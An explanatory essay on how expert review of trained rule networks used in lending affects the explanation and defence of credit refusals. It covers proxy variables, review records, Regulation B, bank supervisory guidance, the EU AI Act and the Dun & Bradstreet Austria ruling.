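A bank that uses a readable rule network can show a refused applicant which facts led to the refusal, whether or not an expert reviewed the network. A review adds a named person's judgement that those facts were valid grounds, and a record of what that person removed and why. Most of a lender's legal duties concern the explanation, so the review often helps with them only indirectly.

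### Explaining a refusal and defending it

Suppose an applicant has values of 0.8 for stable income, 0.4 for low debt and 0.2 for the postcode. In the earlier loan network, before the reviewer removed the postcode, the approval score is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44,

which is well below the 0.65 needed for approval. With a postcode score of 0.9, it would have been 0.72. The bank can therefore explain the refusal completely, because the applicant would have got the loan at a different address. This explanation is accurate and easy to follow, but it makes a very poor defence.

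Straub writes that the goal of explainability "stops short of ideal" because he wants people to be able to defend a decision logically, not just describe how the system reached it. Such a defence needs grounds that are both valid and permitted. A lending specialist may confirm that postcodes predict repayment, while a lawyer objects that the bank can't use them. A spurious rule about savings may be legal. A bank may therefore need both people to approve a rule.

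### Can a reviewed network learn an invalid association?

Straub argues that a network that learns only within approved pathways will not learn invalid associations. The NDSU Research Foundation advertises that the technology reduces legal liability by avoiding decisions based on biased or non-causal associations.

The claim holds for links, because training can't add any. But Straub names limited, skewed and erroneous training data as causes of invalid associations, and his network still takes its weights from the training data.

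Suppose a reviewer approves a rule that combines "unbroken employment" and "repayment record" with equal weights. Men and women both average 0.7 for repayment record. For unbroken employment, men average 0.8 and women 0.5, because more women took time off to raise children. The average scores therefore differ by

0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15.

If the bank's past staff judged applicants harshly for career breaks, training on their decisions could raise the weight on unbroken employment to 0.9. The gap would grow to 0.27, and the repayment record would hardly count. Training would not have added a link, but it would have produced a rule that depends almost entirely on unbroken employment, which nobody approved.

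The reviewer could prevent this by approving a range for each weight as well as the link. With a limit of 0.6, the gap could not exceed 0.18. Straub's published training method has no such limits, so the bank would have to check the weights itself after each round of training.

Indirect paths need a similar check. Russo and Toni's method lets experts cut links in a neural network, but it guarantees only that the network follows the approved direct links. The hidden layers can still capture indirect effects. In a rule network, a reviewer who cuts the link from postcode to approval may leave one from postcode to "stable income", which also leads to approval. A program can list every path that starts from a sensitive fact, so indirect paths are easier to check in a rule network than in a neural network's weights.

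Approval also applies only to the version the reviewer read. Straub's software lets users add to a network after training it and running cases through it, so a bank could add an unreviewed rule in March to a network its expert approved in January.

If the bank reviews every addition, a reviewed network cannot use a direct link that nobody approved. This is an advantage over an ordinary neural network, but it doesn't rule out proxies, badly set weights or an expert's false beliefs. Where nobody understands the subject well, the approved links are partly guesses.

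### What a review record should contain

A signature alone gives a later reader nothing to check. The invented entry below records the removal of the postcode from the loan network.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Version 1.3: "ability to repay" (0.6) and postcode score (0.4) give the approval score |
| Reviewers | Head of consumer lending and a fair-lending lawyer |
| Evidence | A separate model predicts ethnicity from postcode with an AUC of 0.81 |
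| Decision | Replace the postcode with the applicant's repayment record |
| Reason | The postcode describes the applicant's neighbours and is a strong proxy for ethnicity |
| Best argument for keeping it | The AUC for repayment is 0.74 with the postcode and 0.73 with its replacement |
| Result after retraining | Version 1.4: weights of 0.55 and 0.45; the gap in average score between ethnic groups fell from 0.09 to 0.03 |
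| Unresolved | 8% of applicants have no repayment record, and many of them are recent immigrants |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if either weight moves by more than 0.1 |

A colleague can repeat the ethnicity test or dispute the reason. They could do the same with GUIDE's log of accepted, edited and dropped rules only if it included the evidence behind each choice.

Rules that the reviewer kept need entries too. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether the reviewer approved a rule or never read it. The bank should also store each version of the network, so that it can rerun an old application on the version used to decide it.

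### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules. A lender that turns down a consumer must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just cite its internal policies or a low score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, amended other sections in 2026 but not the one on these notices.

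Under the commentary, one acceptable method is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. The table shows this comparison for the loan network after the postcode was removed but before retraining, when the earlier applicant scored 0.55 and missed the threshold by 0.10.

| Fact | Weight | Refused applicant | Average among those who just passed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
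| Stable income | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.025 |
| Low debt | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.050 |
| Repayment record | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.075 |

The bank would give the repayment record as the main reason, followed by the amount of debt. It should name these inputs rather than an intermediate fact such as "ability to repay", which would probably be too vague.

This calculation can be done on any readable network, reviewed or not. The review affects which reasons the bank may have to give. If the postcode had stayed in the network, the bank would have had to tell some applicants that their address was a main reason for refusal. But a lender doesn't have to justify the factors it names, so a notice can meet the legal requirement even if it rests on a spurious rule.

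The review can also help a lender comply with Regulation B's limits on which facts it may score. Under the revised commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound scoring system may use age, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. It may not use any other prohibited characteristic, such as race or sex, as a variable. A reviewer can check the inputs for those characteristics directly, but should be careful with age, because a penalty for old age would appear in Straub's network as a positive weight on a fact such as "young applicant".

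Lenders must also use their own data to revalidate a scoring system often enough to keep it statistically sound. An expert's approval can't replace revalidation, and it would be sensible to revalidate after any substantial edit.

### Proxies and unequal effects under Regulation B

For decades, Regulation B indicated that a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate, if a neutral policy affected a protected group more harshly than others. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and the regulation called it the "effects test". A lender could defend the policy by showing a legitimate reason for it. Under that approach, a review record could help show why the lender kept a rule and which alternatives it had tried.

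In April 2026, the CFPB removed the effects test and stated that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. It argued mainly that the Act has no wording about the effects of a lender's actions, unlike other discrimination laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims. Consumer groups replied that the Act's wording and legislative history support the test. Under the new commentary, ECOA prohibits a neutral criterion only if it serves as a proxy designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic.

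The change took effect on 21 July 2026 but may not last. The Mondaq article *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary* describes a suit that the National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed in Washington in May. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announces a second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed on 29 October. The rule was still in force on 8 November, according to the Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

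Lenders may have some protection if a court strikes the rule down. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* explains that the Act shields lenders who follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds it invalid. What counts as good faith is less certain.

This shift from effects to intent changes how a review record could be used in a dispute. If a trained network picked up a proxy that nobody noticed, the lender has a strong argument under the current rule that it did not intend to discriminate. If the reviewer identified the proxy and the lender kept it, a claimant could point to the entry as evidence of intent. An entry that gives a genuine business reason for keeping the proxy would support the lender, since knowing about an unequal effect is not the same as intending it. An entry that reads only "keep, improves accuracy" would leave the lender's intent much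 more open to dispute.

Banks still have good reasons to test for unequal effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lenders, and some state laws allow them too. A review can show that a bank looked for proxies and what it did about them, but the bank has to measure the effects of its decisions to find out whether the remaining rules affect groups equally.

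### What US bank supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their main 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve's letter to its own supervisors, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), introduced the new text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

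A trained rule network would probably count as a model under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance excludes fixed rule-based software only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it, and a trained network relies on statistics for its weights. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so if a bank used a generative system to draft its rules, as Straub has proposed, the drafting tool would be outside the guidance but the resulting network probably would not.

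Expert review fits the guidance's idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. Reviewers need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A lending specialist who built the network may have only the expertise, and an outside consultant whose objections the bank can ignore lacks the standing.

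The review record would also help with two other parts of the guidance, documentation and the assessment of model design. Documentation can help a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. Assessing whether the model's design is sound includes documenting assumptions and qualitative judgements.

Sign-off isn't enough, though. When a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the guidance recommends evaluating that judgement by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. This is a sensible check on a reviewer who removes good rules, but like a test on held-back cases, it can miss bad rules that fit the data. For example, the bank's outcomes would support the earlier rule that having no job is a good sign.

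The guidance is not binding. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC says the regulators also plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, so more specific expectations may follow.

### Human oversight and explanations under the EU AI Act

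The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A network with trained weights would probably still fall under the Act, even if people wrote every link.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it automatically, and override or stop it. A review before deployment doesn't meet this requirement, because oversight has to continue during use, but the review's record could help the overseers. For example, the unresolved item in the invented entry would alert a loan officer to look more closely at applicants with no repayment record.

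Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that bought its network from another company must therefore give the explanation itself. A readable network helps the bank identify the main elements, and the review record helps it explain why it considers them relevant, but neither shows that the decision was correct for the applicant.

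The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from most of these duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so in practice it may also have little effect on lenders before December 2027.

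### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

European lenders already have to explain some automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer had asked how the assessment worked.

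The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

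A rule network makes such a statement easy to produce. The refused applicant with a score of 0.55 would have reached 0.65 if the repayment record had been 0.7 instead of 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Reducing debt enough to raise "low debt" from 0.4 to 0.8 would have had the same effect, because 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. The bank would need to translate these values into terms the applicant recognises, such as an amount of debt in euros.

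The review makes it more likely that this information is also sensible. If a network still used the postcode, the bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a different address would have led to approval. That would explain the result but give the applicant a reason to challenge it. But the review can't make the explanation clear. A full list of approved rules and weights could be as unhelpful to a customer as a formula.

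The court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A bank may therefore be unable to keep its rules private by calling them a trade secret.

### Objections to relying on a review

An expert's approval does not prove that a rule is valid. If a network contains five false rules and the reviewer independently notices each with a probability of 70%, the chance of catching all five is

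0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

Even a fairly good reviewer will usually approve at least one false rule, but a record of the review makes that approval easier to check. For example, the record may show that no trial supported a causal link. A learned weight alone comes with no stated reason that a reader could examine.

Keeping a record can also increase a bank's legal risk, because it may show that the bank knew about a problem and did nothing. The invented entry notes that many applicants without a repayment record are recent immigrants. If the bank ignored this for two years, a lawyer for one of them could use the entry as evidence against it. Regulation B protects the results of some voluntary self-tests from use in legal proceedings, but only if the test produces information that the lender could not get from its loan files and the lender corrects any likely violation. A review based on past loans would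 probably not qualify.

Leaving problems out of the record would not remove this risk, since anyone who obtained the readable network could find the rule, and witnesses could say what the reviewer knew. The bank would also lose evidence that it had acted reasonably. A better approach is to give every unresolved item an owner and a deadline, and to record what happened. This doesn't help a bank that does not intend to fix the problem, but protecting such a bank is not a good reason to keep worse records.

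Sign-off can also become a formality. A reviewer under pressure to launch a product could approve 126 rules in a few minutes, and the signatures would look the same as after a careful review. The bank can look for warning signs, such as a reviewer who never rejects anything or gives the same reason for every rule. It can also plant false rules to test the reviewer, and make sure the reviewer's pay doesn't depend on the launch date. These measures make careless approval easier to detect, but they can't guarantee careful work.

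None of the laws, guidance or court decisions described here assesses an expert's review of a learned rule network. They show where a record of such a review could be relevant, but not how much weight a court or supervisor would give it. The claim that the review reduces legal risk is therefore plausible but untested in these sources.

### Can the person affected challenge a rule?

The GDPR gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions and have a person reconsider them. Russo and Toni cite this right as one reason to make neural networks contestable, meaning that people can challenge how the networks work and get them changed. Their method shows how a challenge can lead to changes in the model itself.

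The program trains a network to predict each fact, including the outcome, from all the others. It then measures how strongly fact i influences the prediction of fact k:

wᵢₖ = √(Σⱼ θᵢⱼₖ²)

Here θᵢⱼₖ is the weight from fact i to unit j of the first hidden layer in the part of the network that predicts k. The program draws an arrow from i to k if the strength wᵢₖ is larger than both the reverse strength wₖᵢ and a threshold that the expert can change. For example, if the strength from district to loan approval is 0.30, the reverse is 0.10, and the threshold is 0.05, the program draws an arrow from district to approval. If the expert cuts that arrow, the program sets all the weights from district to the first hidden layer in the part that predicts approval to zero before retraining.

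This gives the expert's objection a definite effect, but the expert is not the person whose loan the bank refused. Russo and Toni designed the method for technical experts and say that someone contesting a refusal of credit will often need an explanation in everyday terms. A causal graph would be of little use to most applicants. Applicants might also know that a link is wrong about them without knowing whether it holds for other people.

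A record of the expert's review could help staff respond when an applicant challenges a decision. Suppose a bank refuses a seasonal farm worker because of irregular income. If the worker says the bank recorded the income wrongly, staff can correct the data without looking at the rule. But if the worker says that irregular income is normal in farming and doesn't lead to missed payments, staff can check the record to see why the expert approved the rule. They may find that all the evidence came from salaried workers in cities. The bank could then test the rule on farm workers, correct it if necessary, and rerun past applications to find others it wrongly refused.

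One complaint is weak evidence against a rule, because a rule that is right about most people can still be wrong about one. The bank should still reconsider that person's case, and it should review the rule if similar complaints accumulate. But applicants can't dispute a rule they don't know about, and US lenders have to name only the factor behind a refusal, not the reasoning behind the rule. None of the duties described here clearly entitles applicants to see the reviewer's notes. A bank that wants applicants to raise useful challenges could include a short, plain version of the reviewer's reason with each refusal.
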